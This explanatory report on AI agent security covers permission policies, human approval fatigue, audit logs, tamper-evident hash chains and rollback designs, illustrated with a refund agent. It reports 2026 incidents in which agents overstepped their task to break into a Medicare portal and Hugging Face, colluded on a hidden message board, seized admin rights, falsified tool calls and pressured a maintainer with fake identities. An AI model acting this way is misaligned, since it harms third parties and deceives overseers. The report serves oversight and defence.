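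Suppose the invoices show that the double charge came from a change in the customer's contract. The agent needs to read the contract, but the policy doesn't allow it. Progent can draft an expansion of the policy, and the company can set Progent to refuse all expansions, approve them all, apply a separate rule for each tool or ask a person. Shi and colleagues found that refusing every expansion gave the best security among the automatic settings, while approving them all let the agent finish more work.

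Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, which seems manageable for a reviewer. Benchmark tasks are usually clear from the start, though, and an agent that handles vague complaints would probably need expansions more often. Expansions are also hard to judge, because a ticket that legitimately requires the contract and one that tricks the model into requesting it can produce the same update. For a support desk, it would be sensible to automatically approve reading more of the same customer's records and have a person review any new permission to pay or delete.

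### How much useful work the checks refuse

In the Progent paper, Shi and colleagues report that Progent prevents little or no useful work, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a larger loss in the AgentCap paper. They ran Progent's released code on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, and the agent completed 66, compared with 76 with AgentCap and 79 with no protection. They explain that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so legitimate calls with other values failed.

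They also measured a higher rate of successful attacks against Progent than its developers had. Part of the gap may come from two travel attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues had excluded both because Progent isn't meant to stop them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent, because a model wrote its rules as each task began, while AgentCap had rules written by people who had studied the tasks. Nobody independent has yet compared the two systems with policies of similar quality.

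AgentCap's effect on task completion varies. With GPT-4o, the agent completed six fewer of InjecAgent's 51 ordinary tasks than it did without protection. A support desk could accept three failures in 79 tasks if a person handled the failed tickets, but 13 failures would probably lead staff to loosen the rules until the check protected very little.

### Harm inside the permitted set

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule in its policy. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers described agents that stayed within their allowed workspace but did more than they were asked. Progent doesn't check what an agent writes to people, so if Alice's agent is allowed to reply to customers, it can promise one a year of free service without making a forbidden call.

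A series of permitted actions can also produce a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must send an outside auditor the totals of some invoices, but not the invoices themselves. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

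One monitor records which files and data went into each new file. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares that history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". If evidence is missing, it returns "unknown" rather than "allowed". In simulated workflows, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking the violations it detected reduced the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can follow data only through tools it observes, so a file that an agent processes elsewhere could still get through.

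### Whether permissions can replace judgment

A reader who commented on NIST's post about agent identity objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Shajari (2026) develops this point in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies trust employees with more access than they should use because restraints such as professional standards, supervision and the risk of losing their jobs limit what they do with it. A billing clerk might notice that the same customer reports a double charge every month and ask a colleague before issuing a refund. Software can reproduce some of these restraints, such as by requiring a second person's approval, but an agent has no job to lose, and a company can't assume that it will hold back when it should.

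Shajari proposes letting an agent's authority shrink and recover as conditions change. His example is a trading agent whose developers tested it only in calm markets. If the market turns volatile, the system lowers the agent's limits, even though the agent hasn't changed. Each change in authority gets a new version number. The system rejects any order still queued from before the change, because its approval has the old number. So far he has tested the idea only with simulated trades.

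Alice's company could do something similar by suspending automatic refunds when the day's total reaches twice the usual amount. This would matter more than the limit on each ticket, since an agent that wrongly refunds $40 on each of 1,000 tickets loses $40,000 without exceeding that limit. The suspension would limit the losses from the agent's bad judgment, though it wouldn't improve that judgment. The objection is therefore correct, and it is a reason to keep agents away from decisions in which even one permitted mistake would be too expensive, but permissions are still worth having.

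### When the policy asks a person

A policy check can also send a tool call to a person for approval. The company might allow refunds of up to $40, refuse anything above $100 and ask Alice about amounts in between. This works only if she reads the requests, and the evidence suggests that people often don't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants. The vendor replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

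This decline is an example of *approval fatigue*. The developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action's effect.

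People approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. Adding a summary of the likely consequence reduced this to 24.2%, but the study was too small to establish that the summary was better than the log.

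| Study | People and requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding agent's users, all prompts | 97% |
| Anthropic | Paid testers, one dangerous command each | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, unsafe requests in an ordinary prompt | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, unsafe requests with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% |
| Yan | People who reviewed every action, unrequested actions | 40.3% |
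| Yan | People who wrote rules first, unrequested actions | 66.8% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants may have found some of the unrequested actions useful, and nearly all approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Every other request in Hossain's study was unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert. Anthropic's testers saw an unsafe request after a run of ordinary commands, as a real user would, but they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was replacing the prompts with its own product.

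### Whether a person can review every step

Officials differ on how much human review to require. MeriTalk (2026) reports that at an October meeting in Washington, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies had enough staff after cuts to keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to give agents few privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back. The two may not disagree much, since a person can be in the loop without approving every call.

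Rojas is right about the workload. In Hossain's study, reviewers who saw a summary of the consequence typically took 33 seconds to decide. At that rate, a support desk with 200 refunds a day would need almost two hours of careful reading daily. The reviewers in the study still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a model reviews most actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. But because a model makes the decisions, auto mode doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that Progent's fixed rules do. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

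Another way to reduce prompts is to let an agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic says this reduced prompts in its coding agent by 84%. But an agent that issues a real refund has to change something outside the sandbox.

Asking people about the whole plan may work better. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent proposes, but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Alice could approve a plan to refund $40 for charge 1182, and ordinary code could turn it into the policy for that ticket. If the code didn't do this, the agent could show her one plan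 and carry out another.

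## Audit records and the agent incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal training and testing environment, where its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent had trouble finding the figures, so it entered a closed part of the government system. There it ran commands, read internal files, credentials and statistics, and saved files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

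The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a publicly available email address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

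Those reasons cover only the time after OpenAI knew about the breach, which was at most 40 days. Nobody had noticed it for at least 44 days before that. OpenAI found it only because it began reviewing old training incidents after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI had kept records, but searching them takes a lot of computing power and money. Information Age reports that the company is using about 7,000 processors, costing more than US$500,000 a day, to review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

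### Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had good logs, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it reconstructed more than 17,000 events. The blogger Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and says the company cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face could not tell from these records which model was behind the attack.

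OpenAI held the missing evidence. In its technical report, OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July led it to investigate agents in a cybersecurity test. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account. The two companies linked the agents to the break-in by comparing records that neither could have interpreted alone.

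Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sets of records. The first was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal service. It had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

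The investigators traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents assigned work to one another, and those that took an assignment often passed parts of it on. The attack seems to have begun as an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

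The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated when each action occurred and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to see how much was missing. Most transcripts lacked a small part, and the investigators concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, which this figure doesn't cover.

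The records may not all be accurate either. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot. They found no agent that had succeeded in editing a transcript or the board afterwards, but they could not rule it out. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July.

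The investigators also depended on OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents using seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of the runs, reviewers found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

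Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs that used it, or about one in five. This rate is not reliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which hosts the project, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also belonged to a single sustained effort.

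On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system in an unusual way. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated tools and had experts read the results. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran, and says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

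### Why detection took so long

| Case | Activity began | Operator noticed | Operator told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 19 July, with the link found on 20 July | 20 July |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | Before publishing its report |

Longer delays may be common. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) says that one of three intrusions by Anthropic's models went undetected for months.

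OpenAI had earlier alerts and did too little about them, so better records alone would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, one day before the events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

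OpenAI says the incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The responders probably treated strange behaviour as normal because the test was about hacking. A company can avoid this by writing down, before an agent starts, what it should be doing, and by suspending it by default when it does something else. If Alice's support agent begins reading configuration files, the alert should suspend it until someone finds out why.

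OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run. Kwon told the hearing that this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to a later intrusion within 48 hours.

### What an audit record needs

Many of OpenAI's research programs used the same credential for the internal service, which made it hard for investigators to tell afterwards which program had acted. A record therefore has to name both the agent and the principal. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends recording the person, the agent and the running program separately in every authorization log. Tokens with actor claims can identify the person and the agent.

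Recording the agent's task lets a reviewer judge whether an action makes sense. Reading a government system's credentials is obviously outside a task about spending on skin medicines, but a reviewer who saw only the file access would have to guess. The tool and its parameters show exactly what the agent requested, such as which files it tried to open. The result shows whether the request worked, so a reviewer can tell an attempted intrusion from a successful one.

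The policy decision records which rule allowed or refused the call. In AISI's tests, a log of network permissions would probably have shown the harmful connections as allowed, since the agents had open internet access. Reviewers would at least have learned from it that the rules were too loose. Refused calls belong in the log too, since they can be an early sign of overreach.

Exact times let investigators match one organisation's records with another's. A link to the preceding step shows why the agent acted. When one agent acts on another's message, as hundreds did in July, the link should lead to that message. Investigators can't rely on rerunning the agent to learn why it acted, because AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes.

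For the $40 refund, the record might look like this:

```
{
  "id":         "r-3",
  "time":       "2026-04-02T10:02:14Z",
  "agent":      "support-agent",
  "principal":  "alice",
  "task":       "ticket-5521",
  "tool":       "issue_refund",
  "parameters": { "customer": "C-207", "charge": "1182", "amount": 40 },
  "decision":   "allowed by rule refund-charge-1182",
  "result":     "succeeded, refund 7734",
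  "previous":   "r-2"
}
```

Record `r-1` would be the call that fetched the ticket, and `r-2` the call that listed the March invoices. If the customer later complains, Alice's manager can follow the links back to the message that led to these calls.

The program that enforces the policy should write the record, because the agent must not be able to change or skip it. The program should save the decision before it sends the call and add the result afterwards. Otherwise, a crash just after the call could leave a refund with no record. If an entry has a decision but no result, whoever takes over should check the billing system before paying again.

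### A log that reveals changes

Someone who can edit a log can hide what happened. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it with a hash:

**h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∥ e_i)**

Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash, ∥ means joining two values, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole log.

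You can check a toy version by hand. Each entry is just the amount of a refund, and H is the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 10. The agent issues refunds of $25, $90 and $60, although the second should have been $40.

| Entry | Refund | Previous hash joined to the refund | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1025 | 55 |
| 2 | 90 | 5590 | 61 |
| 3 | 60 | 6160 | 49 |

Suppose someone changes the 90 to 40 to hide the mistake. An auditor recalculates the second hash from 5540 and gets 11, but the log contains 61. If the person has also changed that hash to 11, the third hash should be 93, but the log still contains 49. Deleting the second entry also fails, because joining 55 to 60 gives a hash of 31 instead of 49. With remainders, it is easy to find a different entry that has the same hash. A real system uses a function such as SHA-256, whose hashes are so long that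 finding one is infeasible.

The chain doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite all of it. If that person changes the refund to 40 and the last two hashes to 11 and 93, the log is consistent again. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash, 49, stored where that person can't reach it. The auditor also needs that copy to detect the removal of the last entry, because the shorter log would still be valid. The company should send the latest hash every few minutes to a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor the log's administrators hold. OpenAI's investigators could have used such copies to check whether agents had edited the transcripts after the event.

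A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent finds an administrator's key and uses it to send a refund straight to the billing system, the three logged entries will still pass verification. To find the fourth refund, the company has to compare its log with the billing system's own list of payments. Hashing also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true, so the falsified tool calls in the July transcripts would have received valid hashes too.

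### The agent's own account

An agent's account of its own actions is quick to get but weak evidence, as Replit's agent showed when it made a false statement about recovery. A model may not have access to the facts it needs to explain its actions accurately.

An agent may also misdescribe its actions as it takes them. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository with a description that made it look harmless. In AISI's tests, when someone publicly challenged an agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear innocent.

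Using another model to investigate doesn't solve this. The July transcripts were far too long to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agent that summarised the malicious change to the repository did not make clear that the change was deceptive. A second agent suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues say that their analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. Their conclusions about the agents' motives are therefore less certain than their count of the participants.

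An agent's reasoning at the time of an action is more useful than a later explanation because it can show what the agent was considering before anyone questioned it. Even so, AISI could not determine from its records when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. For the refund, the billing system's record should count for more than the agent's log, and both should count for more than the agent's own account, though that account can still suggest where to look.

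### What the affected party can prove

An organisation that someone else's agent has broken into may have only its own logs. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that official US guidance neglects such organisations. He works for the security company Mitiga, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He also points out that an agent's account of an incident is a claim, not evidence, which matters most to a victim who has to rely on what the agent's operator says.

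NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the guidance on 16 October. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It covers incidents in which the AI system is the source, unlike an ordinary cyberattack, in which the organisation's system is the target. Most of the advice is therefore for the operator. For example, operators should preserve the model and its environment for investigators, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but Hugging Face had neither the model nor its environment.

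Parnes's criticism is partly unfair, because the document addresses victims. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) reports that the document's last stage includes notifying all affected parties, and that the document recommends disclosing incidents as early as possible. But a victim gets this help only after the operator has noticed the incident and decided to follow voluntary advice. The advice would not have helped the Medicare portal between June and August.

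The guidance also excludes actions that result from prompt injection, since it treats the agent as having followed an attacker's instructions. A victim usually can't tell from its own logs whether that happened. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. The article similarly argues that an agent's intent is often unknown during an incident, and that the first question should be whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust has an interest in that conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it, because matching credentials helped the two companies connect their investigations.

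An organization should therefore record the time, credential, network address, request and response for each call to a sensitive system, and keep these records long enough to investigate a late warning. If it deletes its logs after 60 days and then receives a warning like the one Australia got on day 84, it can't check the operator's account against its own evidence. After a warning, it should ask the operator for exact times, the addresses and credentials the agent used, a list of the files the agent opened or changed, and the relevant parts of the transcript.

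Contracts can require some of this. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop wanted contracts to spell out vendors' duties to report incidents. That would help Alice's company if its payment provider's agent went wrong, but an agent can also break into an organisation that has no contract with its operator. A legal duty to report would cover both cases. Australia is considering one, and OpenAI says it would welcome it. The duty should apply as soon as the operator has good reason to suspect a breach, because waiting for a full explanation delayed the Medicare warning.

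### The privacy cost of recording everything

A full transcript of Alice's ticket would include the customer's name, his invoices and whatever else he wrote, perhaps a bank account number or details of an illness that delayed his payment. Copying all this into a log gives more people access to it and makes the log worth stealing. The log would also describe much of Alice's working day, which her employer could use to monitor her for reasons unrelated to security. It would grow quickly too. In BeyondTrust's research, coding agents requested about ten commands for every request they received.

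The case for keeping transcripts is still strong. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of them and found no breach of an Australian government website. It could not have checked this if it had deleted the transcripts. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, and a company that keeps transcripts for only a month could not look back that far.

For a support desk, a reasonable compromise is to keep the short structured records for a year or more and the full transcripts for a few months. Few people should have access to the transcripts, and the system should record each time someone opens one. The structured record should never include passwords or keys, and it can refer to the ticket by number instead of copying its text, as long as the ticket system keeps the original unchanged.

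A tamper-evident log makes deletion harder, since removing a customer's details from an old entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the details separately and putting only their hash in the entry. It can then delete the details and leave the hash, which keeps the chain valid. But someone could work out a short value, such as a refund amount, by hashing every likely amount and comparing the results with the stored hash. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number along with the details. Once both are deleted, nobody can recover the details from the log, and an investigator can no longer check what they were.

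## Research systems that undo an agent's actions

A good audit record lets Alice's company list the changes its agent made, but reversing them is a separate problem. The research systems that attempt it borrow heavily from databases, which have had to handle half-finished work for decades.

### Three kinds of action

The company can reverse some of the agent's actions exactly. It can only compensate for others, and some it can't undo at all.

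| Action | How the company undoes it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a customer's address | It writes the old address back | Nothing, if nobody used the wrong one |
| Refunding $40 | It charges the customer $40 | Two extra entries on his card statement |
| Emailing one customer's invoice to another | It can't | A stranger has the invoice |

Researchers disagree about how to classify payments. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, labels payments and external email as unrecoverable. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a middle class of partially compensable actions and calls for a policy to explicitly authorise any action that can't be compensated for. The cautious approach to refunds is to treat them as irreversible before paying, since the customer's card may decline a new charge to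 recover the money, and as compensable afterwards.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on what has happened since. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested ways of undoing agents' actions in common developer tools, including git *commits* (saved sets of changes). The usual command for removing the latest commit worked when nobody else had changed the code. When a colleague had committed changes after the agent did, the same command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

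### Snapshots, journals and versioned data

A *snapshot* is a copy of a whole system at one moment. It is the simplest recovery tool because the company only needs to know when something went wrong, not what. But restoring a snapshot also removes every good change made since.

A *journal* lists each change with the value before and after it, so a program can undo the changes by working backwards through the list. The audit record of Alice's refund would not be enough, because it holds the values the agent sent but not the values they replaced. The program has to save those before the action, because afterwards they may be gone. CoAgent therefore splits each tool into three parts. In a tool that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and contents, the second deletes it, and the third is a script that can rebuild it from the copy.

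With *versioned data*, the system saves each change to a record as a new version and keeps the old ones. This makes a separate journal unnecessary but takes more storage.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that combines these methods. It logs every file it creates, changes or deletes, and takes a snapshot at each step that modifies files. Its undo command compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ. The log covers only changes the agent makes through its own file tools, and if OpenDev can't write to the log, it keeps working. That is reasonable for editing code, because the user usually has git as well, but a billing agent should stop if it can't write to its log.

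### A refund that fails at the third step

A program can group several changes to one database into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. A refund involves several systems with different owners, and no single database can delay the changes in all of them until the last step succeeds.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with long transactions that tied up a database and delayed shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, which they called a *saga*. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to repair the part it has completed. Alice's refund could be a saga of three steps:

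1. The agent marks charge 1182 as refunded in the billing system. The compensating action marks it as paid again.
2. The agent sends $40 to the customer's card. The compensating action charges the card $40.
3. The agent enters the refund in the company's accounts. The compensating action enters the opposite amount.

Suppose the third step fails because the accountant has closed the books for March. If T stands for a step and C for its compensating action, the system runs:

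**T₁, T₂, T₃ (fails), C₂, C₁**

It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Step three never took effect, so it needs no compensation. The company's records are now consistent, but the customer has seen $40 arrive and disappear, and the company still owes him the money. It would have been better to enter the refund under April and complete the task. Putting the payment last would also have helped, because the entry would have failed before any money moved.

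With the payment last, the third step can fail in a way that is harder to handle. The payment provider sends the $40, but its reply gets lost. A retry could then pay the customer twice, while compensating for the first two steps would leave records showing no payment, even though he received one. *UndoBench* (2026) uses a lost payment reply to explain why recovery has to be tested separately from ordinary competence. Its 36 workflows and 36 faults test whether an agent that can complete a workflow when nothing goes wrong can also repair it after a fault. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes code around the agent that checks the real state before any retry. Here, the code would check with the provider whether charge 1182 already has a refund.

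Other people can also see a saga's unfinished work. After the first step, Bob might look up the charge, find it marked as refunded and tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### Undoing 400 changes out of 10,000 records

The company takes a snapshot of its 10,000 customer records at 10:00. Immediately afterwards, the agent wrongly moves 400 customers to a more expensive plan. By 12:00, when Alice's manager discovers the mistake, staff have made 600 legitimate edits, each to a different record. Fifty of those edits are to records the agent changed.

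| Who changed the record | Records | Restoring the 10:00 snapshot | Selective undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 350 | Corrects the record | Corrects the record |
| Only staff | 550 | Loses the edit | Keeps the edit |
| The agent, then staff | 50 | Loses the staff edit | Leaves the record for merging |
| Nobody | 9,050 | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

Restoring the snapshot fixes all 400 mistakes and loses all 600 edits. *Selective undo* aims for the state that would have resulted if the agent's change had never happened and everything after it had, as *Baseline* (2025) defines it. If the database numbers the versions of each record, ordinary code can run an instruction like this for each of the 400:

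```
set plan = "standard"
    where customer == "C-207" and version == 18
```

The agent created version 18. If nobody has edited the record since, the condition holds and the code restores the old plan. If a member of staff has saved version 19, the code leaves the record unchanged and adds it to a list. The code restores 350 records and lists 50. *Can You Undo It?* tested a conditional update of this kind on a small database. The update restored the agent's row when somebody had later edited a different row, and left the agent's row unchanged when somebody had later edited that row.

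Checking only whether the customer is still on the expensive plan would be riskier. An employee might have phoned him, learned that he wanted it and saved the record again, and the code would then undo a person's decision.

*EvoUndo* (2026) compared restoring a full snapshot with undoing changes selectively in an agent's *harness*, the code and settings around the model. In each of 300 tasks, the system had to undo one change and preserve a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Selective methods did better, though less so when the later change was in the same part of the harness.

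Many of the 50 listed records will be easy to restore. If someone corrected a phone number, software can restore the plan and keep the new number, since the two changes affect different fields. But if someone gave the customer a discount because his price had gone up, a person has to decide whether the customer can keep it.

Now suppose that at 11:00 the billing system emailed all 400 customers about their new price. No form of undo can recall those emails, so the company has to send 400 corrections, including to the 350 customers whose records are right again. Some customers may have cancelled in response, and staff will have entered the cancellations. These are among the 50 edits that selective undo preserves, even though the agent's mistake caused them. Restoring the snapshot could make things worse, because if the list of sent emails is in the same database, the company also loses its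 record of whom to write to.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. The company could then trace the 400 bad records to each email that relied on them. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any rollback mechanism.

### GoEX and checking afterwards

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design for undoing agents' actions. People usually approve an agent's code or action before it runs, but code is hard to read. The researchers argued that people can often judge the result more easily, and that they can wait to do so if a bad result can be reversed or limited.

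GoEX therefore has two parts, undo and *damage confinement*. Where the system has full access, as with files or a database, it can undo actions by keeping earlier versions. Where it has less access, as with a mail service, it can save a local copy of an email before the agent deletes it. Keeping every version uses a lot of resources, so the system groups actions and saves its state at certain points that it can return to. Damage confinement is for actions that can't be undone. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, or trust it to order a pizza but not to use a bank account.

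Checking afterwards works well for a reply to one ticket, which Alice can read in seconds, but badly for the 400 records, because she would have to notice that 4% of the customers were on the wrong plan, and emails go out while she is looking. Damage confinement is largely the same as least privilege, and it helps little when the agent's job is to issue refunds. Later systems rely less on a person noticing the problem and have software decide when to undo the agent's actions.

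### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents that plan together. The system pairs each operation with a compensating action and records the data the agents are working on, their operations and reasons, and how the operations depend on one another.

SagaLLM's main addition to an ordinary saga is the record of dependencies. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM finds the hotel and train bookings that relied on it and cancels them. For Alice's refund, it could tell that a reply promising the customer $40 depends on the payment, while a corrected phone number doesn't. Because models are poor at finding their own errors, separate agents check the work at critical points, each with only a small amount of text to consider.

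Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems. One was a Thanksgiving dinner with rules such as having the turkey in the oven by 2:00 pm. In another, a traffic alert disrupted journeys to a wedding. They report that SagaLLM kept to the constraints better than models working alone, especially when plans changed. These tests provide useful evidence about replanning, but less about reversing real payments.

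SagaLLM uses sagas rather than *two-phase commit*, in which every system has to agree before any step becomes final, because two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave agents waiting. However, SagaLLM's checking agents need model calls that a conventional saga doesn't.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for using model prompts to find the inputs for compensating actions. This is a serious weakness for payments. An agent reversing refund 7734, for example, might get the wrong refund number or amount from the model and make a second mistake. Ordinary code can copy both values from the journal instead.

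### STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair failures in cloud services. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, but neither may change anything. A third makes repairs, and a fourth can undo them.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS measures how bad things are with a severity score:

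**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. If the score after the repair is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a bad software update raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the update and the score returns to 15.

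All this depends on every command having an exact inverse. STRATUS refuses or replaces destructive commands that don't have one. For instance, when an agent asks to delete a file, the tool moves it to a backup volume instead.

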